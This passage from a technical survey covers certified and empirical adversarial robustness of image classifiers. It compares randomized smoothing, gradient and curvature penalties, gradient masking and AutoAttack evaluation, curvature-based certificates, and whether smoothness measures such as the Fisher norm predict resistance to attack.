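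Cohen and colleagues also prove that p_A and p_B alone cannot certify a larger radius, because the bound is exact for a linear classifier. The ramp network gives the same labels as a linear classifier with its boundary at 0.5. At x = 2 with σ = 0.5, the positive class has probability Φ(3), so the radius is exactly 1.5, the full distance to the boundary. The Lipschitz constant of the ramp's score certified a radius of only 0.5. Smoothing does better here because it uses only the labels, so the flat part of the score doesn't reduce the radius.

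### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the averaged classifier g. The base classifier f may still have adversarial examples well inside the certified radius, so anyone relying on the certificate also has to predict by voting over noisy copies of the input. Prediction needs fewer copies than certification. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' program took 0.15 seconds to predict with 100 copies but 110 seconds to certify with 100,000. When predicting, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain more often by moving the input to a point where two classes nearly tie, and the certificate does not rule this out.

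The theorem holds for any f, but the radii are useful only if f can classify noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues train f on noisy images. Salman and colleagues train f on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, which raised certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58%. Small spectral norms may also help. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) derives a radius that depends on these norms for classifiers that randomise the weights as well as the input, and proposes a penalty to reduce the norms.

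More recent systems put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the noise. The denoiser makes more mistakes at the noise levels that large radii require. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to classify correctly despite these mistakes, which raised certified robust accuracy on MNIST at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

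Hu and colleagues argue in the appendix to their LipNeXt paper that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because up to 0.1% of its certificates may be false, and that reducing this rate would take many more samples. They overstate the extra sampling needed. Cutting the permitted failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of unanimous votes needed for a given radius. In the example with 90,000 votes out of 100,000, it lowers the radius by less than 1%. Rounding errors can make deterministic certificates false too, as Murray showed. The stronger objection is that smoothing takes thousands of runs for every input, while a Lipschitz certificate takes one.

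### Accuracy and cost on ImageNet

The table compares methods on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 1. The denoised, Multiscale and Dual figures come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025). For smoothing methods, abstentions count as errors, even in clean accuracy.

| Method | Runs per input | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at radius 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original smoothing (2019) | 100,000 | 57 | 37 |
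| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 10,000 | 74.4 | 52.4 |
| Multiscale smoothing | 10,000 per round | 75.0 | 41.0 |
| Dual smoothing | 10,000 per stage | 74.0 | 48.0 |
| LiResNet | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Smoothing with a denoiser certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt but needs about 10,000 times as many runs. Part of its advantage is that it can use large pretrained models unchanged, in this case a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. Hu and colleagues object that most smoothing papers test on at most 1,000 images. With 500 images, as in Cohen and colleagues' test, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, far too small to explain a gap of 30 points. The objection matters more for small improvements. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports a gain of two points in clean accuracy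 over the standard denoised method, but it tests on 250 images, so the gain amounts to only five of them.

The gap narrows at smaller radii. At a radius of about 0.14, smoothing a standard ResNet with 2,000 runs certified 56.1% of images correctly, compared with 41.2% for LipNeXt. The methods are closer still on CIFAR-10. Denoised smoothing certified 57.0% at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt with generated training data had higher clean accuracy and certified 55.8% at radius 0.42.

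Sun and colleagues designed Dual smoothing so that the noise level σ need not be the same for every input. Low noise gives high accuracy at small radii but cannot certify large ones, while high noise can certify large radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. Their theorem allows σ to vary between inputs as long as it is constant throughout each certified ball. One smoothed classifier selects σ and certifies that choice, and another uses that σ to predict the label. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. On CIFAR-10, Dual smoothing took 22.6 seconds per input, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

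The Dual smoothing paper reports a 17.1% improvement on ImageNet at radius 1, but this is a relative gain over Multiscale, an earlier method with variable noise. In the paper's table, a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than Dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5. Dual smoothing did better only at radius 2, where it certified 17.0% and the fixed setting certified nothing.

### Can a certificate need fewer runs?

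*RRISE* (2026) describes methods that save samples without weakening the guarantee, either by using fewer on easy inputs or by reusing information across related classifiers. Two other proposals from 2026 save many more samples but change the guarantee.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the noisy runs with a calculation. They approximate the network near x by a linear function, calculate how noise would spread that function's scores, and sample from a simple distribution fitted to the result. Certification was up to 494 times faster on small devices, and they say the method keeps the formal guarantee. But the samples bound the top probability of the approximation, which guarantees nothing about the real network unless the approximation error is also bounded.

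This can fail on the ramp network, whose slope at x = 2 is zero, so the linear approximation implies that noise never changes the label. If we treat the last layer's weights as certain, 100,000 samples with σ = 0.5 would all get the same label and give a radius of 1.9, although the boundary is only 1.5 away. Goodfellow pointed out the same weakness in CLEVER.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept a weaker guarantee. Their program, ProxC, approves or rejects an input after one noisy run, for instance by checking whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. It uses a sample of unlabelled inputs to set the threshold so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are both approved and relabelled because of an attack.

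The smoothing bound extends this guarantee to attacked inputs. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, an error rate of 2.7% on unattacked inputs can rise to at most 5% under attack, so the simplest version of ProxC targets an error rate of 2.7%. At radius 1, the same 5% limit would require an error rate of 0.013% on unattacked inputs. The program would then need about 7,500 calibration inputs before it could approve anything, so the method suits small radii.

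On ImageNet at radius 0.14, ProxC approved 56.1% of inputs, whether or not their labels were correct, while full smoothing certified 70.1%. ProxC needed 51 runs per input, 50 of them to choose the label, while full smoothing needed 2,000. With full smoothing as a fallback for rejected inputs, ProxC approved 72.4% and averaged 829 runs. If 5% of all inputs can be false approvals, that is about 9% of the inputs ProxC approved without the fallback. Like average smoothness, the guarantee doesn't protect any particular input.

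### Smoothing features instead of labels

Many vision models turn an image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, that several other programs use. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) average this vector over noise instead of taking a vote on labels. Their certificate is about cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

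Let c be the average cosine similarity between the features of the clean image and those of its noisy copies, and let S = (1 + c)/2. This puts the similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 1/σ-Lipschitz result applies to it. After any attack of l2 length r, the similarity between the averaged features and the original clean features is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1,

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) exceeds r/σ. If σ is 0.5 and c is 0.8, an attack of length 0.25 leaves a similarity of at least 0.57, and the similarity stays above 0.5 up to a radius of 0.30.

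A single bound on the features can cover every task that compares vectors by cosine similarity, such as matching images with captions. It does not certify the text that a language model writes from those features, so Xia and colleagues test the robustness of that text with attacks. Most encoders have a low S because they were not trained on noisy images. Xia and colleagues therefore add a denoiser before the encoder and a small correction network after it, without changing the encoder.

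### The limit for l-infinity perturbations

Gaussian smoothing certifies an l2 ball. An l-infinity perturbation of size r can have an l2 length of r√d, so the simplest l-infinity certificate divides the l2 radius by √d. Salman and colleagues obtained useful results this way for small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, an l2 radius of 0.435 covers an l-infinity perturbation of 2/255, and they certified 68.2% of images at that size. On ImageNet they certified 38.2% at an l2 radius of 1.5, which they equate with 1/255. (The exact conversion is 1.52, so their radius falls slightly short.)

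Certifying against larger perturbations requires more noise. Covering l-infinity perturbations of 8/255 on ImageNet takes an l2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 votes agreed, σ would have to be at least 3.2, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing the type of noise does not remove the problem. In 2020 Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that any noise that certifies a fixed l-infinity radius for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to √d in almost every pixel.

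Higher resolution offsets some of this. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and averaging them cancels some of the noise. Averaging 7-by-7 blocks of a 224-by-224 image would reduce the noise's standard deviation from 3.2 to about 0.46. But the resulting image would be only 32 by 32 pixels, and the classifier would have to give almost all of its noisy copies the same label.

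## Does penalising gradients and curvature make a network robust?

Averaging over noise makes any classifier smooth, but every prediction then takes many runs of the network. An alternative that avoids the repeated runs is to train an ordinary network with a penalty wherever its loss is steep or sharply curved near a training image. The best of these penalties make a network almost as hard to attack as adversarial training does. On their own they don't prove that a network is robust, because they are computed only at or near the training images, and a proof needs a bound on the curvature everywhere an attacker can reach.

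### What a gradient penalty measures

An input-gradient penalty adds a multiple of ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ to the training loss, where ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the image x. The l1 norm is the right choice against l-infinity attacks of size ε, because to a first approximation such an attack can raise the loss by up to ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. A Jacobian penalty instead penalises the derivatives of all the network's scores, usually through the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. If this norm is small, no tiny step can change the scores much.

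The guarantee does not extend beyond tiny steps. At x = 2 the ramp network's gradient is 0, so the penalty there is 0, although the slope is 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. The steep part could be much closer. The network

ReLU(20(x − 1.9)) − ReLU(20(x − 1.9) − 1) − 0.5

is also flat at x = 2, but its decision boundary is at 1.925 and its slope there is 20. A gradient penalty at x = 2 cannot tell the two networks apart.

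A penalty on the loss gradient also depends on the scale of the scores. At x = 0.8, the ramp network's score is 0.3 and the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss has size 0.43. Multiplying the score by 100 makes the network much more confident, which shrinks the gradient to about 10⁻¹¹, but the boundary is still 0.3 away. Misclassified training images limit this effect, because their loss gradients grow by a factor of 100 or more.

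### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, which Goodfellow cited in his criticism of CLEVER, can also make attacks fail on a network that isn't robust, because most attacks follow the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reserves the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that mask gradients by design, for example with layers that have no derivative. Other networks learn to mask their gradients during training.

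Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. An attack on its cross-entropy loss lowered this only to 79.7%, because the model's scores were so large that almost every entry of the gradient rounded to zero. Dividing the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, made a gradient attack effective again. A combination of four attacks lowered the accuracy to 40.2%.

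That combination, AutoAttack, became the standard test. Two of its attacks use projected gradient descent with automatic step sizes, and one of these maximises a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

−(true class's score − best rival's score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Square Attack, another of the four attacks in AutoAttack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

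Even ordinary networks mask some gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, attacked a standard ImageNet classifier with ten gradient steps. The attack failed on 0.25% of the images, where the gradient's l1 norm averaged 0.03, compared with about 3,000 on the rest. AutoAttack then succeeded on every image the network had classified correctly, so the images with tiny gradients were still vulnerable.

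Masked gradients can also be large but point the wrong way. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network against FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. With perturbations of 16/255, the network classified 88.5% of images correctly under FGSM and none under projected gradient descent. In such networks the loss rises sharply close to the image and then falls again, so one large step overshoots the peak. Warning signs of masking include a gradient-free attack that succeeds more often than gradient-based ones, accuracy that doesn't fall as perturbations grow, and an attack that fails on some images even when the perturbation size is unlimited.

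Gradient penalties are natural suspects, because they shrink the quantity that attacks follow. As Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues pointed out in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), earlier papers on these penalties had either not shown much robustness on complex datasets or not tested it thoroughly. But Gomes found no sign of masking in three networks trained with Jacobian penalties. They were simply weak. Under AutoAttack at 8/255 their accuracy was between 4% and 10%, and the strongest penalty cut clean accuracy to 63.5%. (All the AutoAttack scores are multiples of half a percent, which suggests a sample of only about 200 images.)

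*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists masking among the most common reasons why a defence appears to work but later fails.

### Curvature regularisation

To study how adversarial training changes the shape of the loss, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a trained image classifier on adversarial images and compared the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input before and after. The eigenvalues became much smaller, so the loss around a typical image was closer to linear. This made the network more robust and also made simple attacks almost as effective as elaborate ones. Before fine-tuning, accuracy at 4/255 was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under a 20-step attack. Afterwards, it was 61.0% and 56.9%.

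To explain why low curvature might help, they approximated the loss near x by a quadratic function with gradient g and Hessian H. In a two-class problem, the network makes a mistake when the loss reaches a threshold. Let c be the distance from the current loss to that threshold and ν the largest eigenvalue of H. If ν is positive, the shortest perturbation that causes a mistake has a length of at least

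(−‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + 2νc)) / ν.

An upper bound has the same form but replaces ‖g‖ with the component of the gradient along the direction of greatest curvature. Both bounds shrink as ν grows, and they are equal if the gradient points exactly in that direction. In practice, the cosine of the angle between the two averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

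The argument describes the approximation, not the network, so it certifies nothing. It also suggested a penalty, called CURE, which they used to test whether low curvature is a cause of robustness or only a by-product:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

The vector z has length 1 and points along the signs of the gradient. CURE therefore compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a distance h away, so it can detect a kink between the two points that the Hessian at a single point would miss. Checking one direction is still useful because only a few of the Hessian's eigenvalues are large. This choice of direction fails for the ramp network at x = 2, where the gradient is zero and so has no sign.

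On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, fine-tuning with CURE raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from zero to 36.3% for a small network and 41.4% for a large one. Adversarial training reached 43.7% and 45.8%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the results "on par", though CURE was 7.4 and 4.4 points lower. CURE needed two backward passes per training step, while strong adversarial training needs about ten. The gain was not due to gradient masking, since 100 attack steps lowered the large network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was less effective than the gradient-based one. Reducing curvature therefore accounts for much of the benefit of adversarial training, but not all.

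### Local linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the largest error of a linear prediction within the allowed perturbations:

γ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

By the triangle inequality, no perturbation δ can change the loss by more than |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ. This bound holds without any quadratic approximation. For the ramp network's score at x = 2 with ε = 1.5, the linear approximation predicts no change, but the score falls by as much as 0.5, so γ is 0.5 and accounts for the slope missing from the gradient at x = 2. But a program has to search for the maximum, so the computed value is only a lower bound on the true γ and does not certify robustness.

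Local linearity regularisation (LLR) searches for the perturbation with the largest error and penalises both γ and the change that the gradient predicts for that perturbation. The search can be as short as two steps. Adversarial training with one or two attack steps produced networks that scored 0% under the strongest attack, and their γ was about 100 times larger than with four or more steps. A network trained on γ alone with two search steps scored 44.5%. The 2022 paper *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* uses a similar penalty to stop single-step adversarial training from collapsing in this way.

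On CIFAR-10, LLR reached 52.8% under the strongest attack, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR reached 47.0%, compared with 39.7%, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. These ImageNet scores come from 1,000 images and a weaker attack than on CIFAR-10. At 16/255, LLR scored 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

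### How the scores have aged

The table gives Croce and Hein's retests of CIFAR-10 models at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Reported under attack (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, small network | 80.4 | 36.3 | 33.7 |
| CURE, large network | 83.1 | 41.4 | 38.5 |
| LLR | 86.3 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| Adversarial training (2018) | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| Adversarial training with extra data (2019) | 89.7 | 62.5 | 59.5 |

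CURE's reported score fell by about three points under AutoAttack, no more than adversarial training's did. LLR was the only one of the 49 models whose score did not fall. So both penalties gave real robustness, but by 2019 extra training data had already made more difference.

The plain gradient penalty performed better than its reputation suggested on networks that did not use ReLU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied it to ImageNet classifiers, including a Swin transformer, which uses GeLU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. They measured robustness against AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255.

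| Network | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | Gradient penalty | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 with GeLU | Gradient penalty | 60.3 | 30.0 |
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | Adversarial | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| ResNet-50 with GeLU | Adversarial | 59.3 | 32.6 |
| Swin transformer | Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 51.6 |
| Swin transformer | Adversarial | 77.2 | 56.1 |

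Changing the activation raised the score by 23 points with the gradient penalty and by one point with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that a ReLU network's gradient jumps at every kink, so a weight update calculated to reduce the penalty may not do so. This may also be why earlier gradient penalties seemed so weak, although they differed in other ways too. The Swin transformer with the penalty was trained without perturbed images and needed 63% as much computation as adversarial training. It still scored 4.5 points lower, and the gap widened under larger perturbations but stayed below 10 points. A larger Swin transformer with adversarial training scored 59.6%.

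The same paper also reports a way to improve robustness without penalising the gradient's size. Training the class gradients to line up with the edges in each image gave 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### From curvature to a certificate

A bound on curvature turns the quadratic argument into a proof. Let m be the margin over a rival class at x, g the norm of the margin's gradient there, and K a proved upper bound on the spectral norm of the margin's Hessian. A perturbation of length r leaves a margin of at least

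m − gr − Kr²/2,

because the gradient can have grown by at most Kr on the way. Setting this to zero gives the certified radius:

r = (−g + √(g² + 2Km)) / K.

The program computes r for every rival class and keeps the smallest. With m = 0.5, g = 0.2 and K = 1, the radius is about 0.82, while a Lipschitz constant of 1 certifies only 0.5. The curvature certificate does better because it uses the gradient at x and allows for steeper slopes only as the perturbation moves away from x. It loses this advantage if K is too large. In this example, the two certificates are equal at K = 3.2, and K = 10 gives a radius of only 0.30. The second version of CLEVER uses the same formula with a sampled K instead of a proved one.

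Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, proved a local version in which the bound K has to hold only within a ball, though the guarantee, as usual, extends no further than the ball's radius. They also penalised the Hessian's norm during training, but only at the training images. On Fashion-MNIST, this gave better accuracy under attack than a gradient penalty, but worse accuracy than adversarial training for perturbations of l2 length up to 4.

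### Why ReLU networks need different treatment

A ReLU network's second derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the kinks. Setting K to 0 in the formula gives a radius of m/g. For the ramp network at x = 2, this is 0.5 divided by 0, or infinity. The formula fails because no finite K allows for the jump in the gradient at the kink.

Replacing ReLU with softplus removes the kinks and caps the ramp's curvature at k/4, where k sets how sharply softplus bends. The decision boundary stays at 0.5. At x = 2, the certified radius is 0.98 for k = 4, 0.63 for k = 10 and 0.20 for k = 100. The certified radius shrinks as softplus gets closer to ReLU, even though the network's decisions stay the same.

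One remedy is to find a smooth function that lies below the margin. For the ramp network at x = 2, the parabola 0.5 − (x − 2)²/4 never exceeds the score and reaches zero at a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41, which certifies a radius close to the true distance of 1.5. In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi construct such quadratic lower bounds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The rest of their method requires smooth activations.

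### Certificates from the Hessian

Singla and Feizi bound the Hessian's eigenvalues from below and above, and use both bounds to search for the nearest point on the decision boundary. If f is the margin and x₀ the input, they minimise

½‖x − x₀‖² + ηf(x)

over x. For a suitable range of η, the first term curves upwards more strongly than ηf can curve downwards. The sum is then convex, so a program can find its minimum reliably. Every such minimum gives a lower bound on half the squared distance to the boundary. If the minimiser for the best η lies on the boundary itself, it is provably the closest adversarial example, and the certificate is exact. This happened for 44% of MNIST images on a two-layer network trained with a curvature penalty, and for 20% on a four-layer one.

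The curvature bound is a sum with one term per hidden layer, and each term contains the square of the product bound for the layers up to that point, so the bound grows very quickly with depth unless training restrains it. The table shows average certified radii for sigmoid networks on MNIST. CROWN is a verifier that uses bounds on slopes.

| Layers | CROWN, ordinary training | Curvature, ordinary training | CROWN, with penalty | Curvature, with penalty |
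|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.485 | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 3 | 0.246 | 0.069 | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 4 | 0.195 | 0.005 | 0.406 | 1.053 |

Penalising the bound lowered clean accuracy by at most one percentage point and made the four-layer network's certificate more than 200 times larger. These figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because Singla and Feizi sampled only correctly classified images and, unless they say otherwise, checked only the runner-up class, although a third class could overtake the predicted class before the runner-up does.

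### Compositional bounds and anchored constants

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, give a rule for bounding curvature one layer at a time. Suppose a function g feeds into a function f, with Lipschitz constants L_g and L_f and curvature bounds K_g and K_f. Under the l2 norm, the combined function has curvature at most

K_g L_f + K_f L_g².

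The first term covers changes in g's Jacobian, which f can amplify, and the second covers changes in f's Jacobian. The second term contains L_g twice because f's input moves up to L_g times as far as x does, and the chain rule then multiplies by g's Jacobian, which contributes another factor of L_g. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the layers' curvatures add up, so the bound grows only in proportion to depth. The rule also covers convolutions and residual connections, and it leads directly to the formula for the radius, so no search is needed.

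They tighten the result with the anchored Lipschitz constant, which is the centred constant from earlier with the whole input space as its region. For the ramp network at x = 2, this constant is 0.5, because the largest average slope from that point is a fall of 1 over the distance of 2 to x = 0. It certifies a radius of 1, twice what the global constant gives. The same idea applies to the layer-by-layer rule for the gradient, where the norm of g's Jacobian at x replaces one factor of L_g and g's anchored constant replaces the other.

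A bound on curvature can also prove that an attack exists. A step of length r in the steepest downhill direction leaves a margin of at most m − gr + Kr²/2, which reaches zero if g² is at least 2Km. With m = 0.1, g = 0.5 and K = 1, every perturbation shorter than 0.17 is safe, and some perturbation of length 0.28 brings the margin to zero. For a CIFAR-10 network at radius 36/255, Entesari and colleagues used proofs of safety and proofs of attack to place robust accuracy between 47.2% and 49.7%. An ordinary gradient attack gave a tighter upper limit of 48.5%.

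Their certified accuracies are modest. A convolutional network with 0.7 million parameters reached 49.5% at radius 36/255, compared with 36.3% for a method that used only Lipschitz bounds. Adding a curvature penalty to a small network of SLL layers raised certified accuracy from 45.0% to 46.6% at that radius and from 26.5% to 31.6% at 108/255, but lowered clean accuracy from 57.2% to 53.2%. The far larger LipNeXt reaches 73.2% certified accuracy at 36/255 using only its Lipschitz constant, and nobody has shown that curvature bounds stay useful at that size.

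### Low curvature without a proof

Other researchers reduce curvature through the architecture and test the result with attacks. Entesari and colleagues report that the low-curvature networks of Srinivas and colleagues combine a centred softplus with batch normalisation whose Lipschitz constant is bounded, and that this combination improved robustness in experiments.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) tries to stabilise attributions, which explain how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. It favours lowering input curvature indirectly because this is more efficient than an explicit penalty. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studies how sharply the activation function bends, but measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights. That curvature may affect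 how well robustness carries over to new images, but it cannot replace K in the radius formula because an attacker changes the input, not the weights.

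## Which measures of smoothness predict resistance to attack?

A measure of smoothness that reliably predicted which networks resist attack would let engineers compare networks without attacking each one, even if it couldn't prove that any of them was robust. Several papers report a link between smoothness and resistance to attack, but the evidence is thin. Most of it comes from comparing two to four networks, and a ranking that holds on one dataset can reverse on another.

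### What a fair test needs

Testing whether a smoothness measure predicts robustness requires a strong attack, ideally a combination of attacks such as AutoAttack, because a weak one can fail on a fragile network. Gradient masking makes this problem worse: a fragile network with tiny gradients gets a good smoothness score and also defeats attacks that follow the gradient, so both results wrongly suggest that it is robust.

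The networks being compared should have about the same clean accuracy. Otherwise the comparison favours bad classifiers, because a network that gives every input the same scores is perfectly smooth and no attack can change its predictions.

Multiplying all of a network's scores by a positive constant changes no decision, so it should not change the measure either. The Lipschitz constant and the gradient norm both change under this scaling, but the margin divided by either one does not.

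A test also needs many networks. With only four, a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the attack's ranking, and trying several measures against several attacks makes a chance match more likely. None of the experiments below meets all these conditions.

### Two matched pairs

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) compared two small CIFAR-10 classifiers, both about 45% accurate. They trained one with Muon, an optimiser whose weight updates have a limited spectral norm, and shrank any large singular values after each step. They trained the other with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and ordinary weight decay. The product bound was 15.2 for the Muon model and 7,618.8 for the AdamW model.

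They then attacked 2,000 test images with l2 perturbations of increasing size. The network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy as the perturbations grew. Its average probability for the correct class started lower than the other network's but fell slowly, while the other's dropped sharply.

These bounds use root-mean-square lengths, which divide the l2 norm of a vector by the square root of its number of entries. For a network with 3,072 inputs and 10 output scores, this makes the bounds about 17.5 times larger than under l2. The l2 bounds are therefore about 0.87 and 435.

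The second bound is 501 times the first, but that ratio depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing the last layer of the AdamW network by 501 would give both networks the same bound, and every adversarial example would still work. Newhouse and colleagues acknowledge this kind of rescaling in their work on transformers, but they report no margins for the two classifiers, so it is unclear how much of the gap is only a difference in scale. The lower starting probability suggests that some of it is. They also trained the networks with different optimisers and don't name the attack. The result goes in the expected direction, but it comes from only one pair of weak classifiers.

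Xu and Sivaranjani matched their networks more closely. They trained two MNIST classifiers with the same architecture to at least 98% accuracy, penalising the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian in only one. They attacked both with 40 steps of projected gradient descent at eight l2 radii from 1/256 to 1/2, and recorded how often the prediction changed. For the same radii, they computed certified upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant around 20 sampled points. At every radius, the penalised network had a smaller average bound and its predictions changed less often.

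The results at eight radii are weaker evidence than they appear. Within one network, the true local constant and the true share of vulnerable images can only rise with the radius, because a larger ball contains the smaller one, so the two would rise together even if smoothness had nothing to do with robustness. Only the comparison between the networks is informative, and that is again a single pair. Comparing certified radii would have removed the effect of scale, since they divide the margin by the constant, but Xu and Sivaranjani report them only for the penalised network.

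### A smaller constant without more resistance

A smaller local Lipschitz constant does not always make a network more resistant to attack. In Han and Kim's experiment on CIFAR-10, linearity grafting, which replaces some of a network's ReLUs with linear functions, cut the local constant by three quarters. Accuracy under attack nevertheless fell, because the grafted network classified fewer clean images correctly. Among the images that each network classified correctly, the share that withstood the attack barely changed, from 78.7% before grafting to 79.3% afterwards.

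Verified accuracy, however, rose considerably. In this experiment, the local constant was a much better predictor of how often a verifier could prove robustness than of how often an attack would succeed. That makes sense because a verifier has to allow for every slope it cannot rule out, including slopes that no attack can exploit.

### Weighting the Jacobian by confidence

The Fisher information measure combines the network's slope with its confidence. Let p be the list of class probabilities that softmax produces, and J the Jacobian of the scores before softmax. The Fisher information matrix at x is

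F(x) = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J,

where diag(p) is a diagonal matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. The matrix in brackets is the covariance of a label drawn at random from the model's own probabilities. It shrinks to zero as the model becomes certain of one class.

A small perturbation δ changes the predicted probabilities by approximately ½δᵀF(x)δ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The spectral norm of F(x) therefore determines the effect of the worst small perturbation of a given l2 length. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes averaging this norm over a set of images, or averaging its reciprocal so that higher values mean more robustness. F(x) has a row for every pixel, but a much smaller matrix with one row per class has the same spectral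 norm, so the calculation is feasible for large images.

With two classes, the spectral norm of F(x) is p(1 − p)‖g‖², where p is the probability of one class and g is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. If ‖g‖ is 2, the measure falls from 1.0 at p = 0.5 to 0.36 at p = 0.9, so greater confidence lowers it even though ‖g‖ is unchanged. This seems reasonable, because for a given ‖g‖ a more confident prediction has a larger margin and takes a larger perturbation to overturn.

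But confidence also depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the score difference is linear and p is 0.9, so that the difference is ln 9, or about 2.2, and the boundary is 1.10 away. Doubling the scores doesn't move the boundary, but it raises p to 0.988 and lowers the measure to 0.19. Halving the original scores lowers p to 0.75 and also gives a measure of 0.19. Multiplying the original scores by ten gives a measure of about 10⁻⁷. An overconfident network can therefore do very well on the Fisher measure without being any harder to attack.

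The two-class case also resolves a discrepancy between the paper's main text and its appendix. Zhang and colleagues bound the Fisher norm by the squared spectral norm of J times a confidence factor, which is the largest value of pₖ(1 − pₖ) in the main text and twice that in the appendix. If the two scores have slopes 1 and −1, the squared norm of J is 2, and at p = 0.5 the true Fisher norm is 1.0. The main text's bound is 0.5, which is too low, while the appendix's bound equals the true value.

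### How well does the Fisher measure predict attacks?

Zhang and colleagues compared four CIFAR-10 networks they had trained on adversarial examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack. They used samples of 500 images and ran each attack for 20 steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The attack columns give the percentage of correctly classified images on which each attack succeeded.

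| Network | Gradient norm | Fisher norm | Average reciprocal of Fisher norm | Carlini–Wagner (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.47 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.6 | 94.8 |
| ResNet18 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 23.0 | 89.2 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.4 | 97.0 |
| VGG16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.3 | 56.0 |

The Fisher norm ranks the networks in the same order as the gradient norm, and both wrongly rank ViT-B-16, a transformer, as more robust than ResNet18. The average reciprocal ranks the networks in the same order as their resistance to the Carlini–Wagner attack, but not their resistance to PGD, to which ViT-B-16 is the most vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks were trained against a different attack. But they present the measure as independent of any attack, so it should also predict resistance to attacks not used in training.

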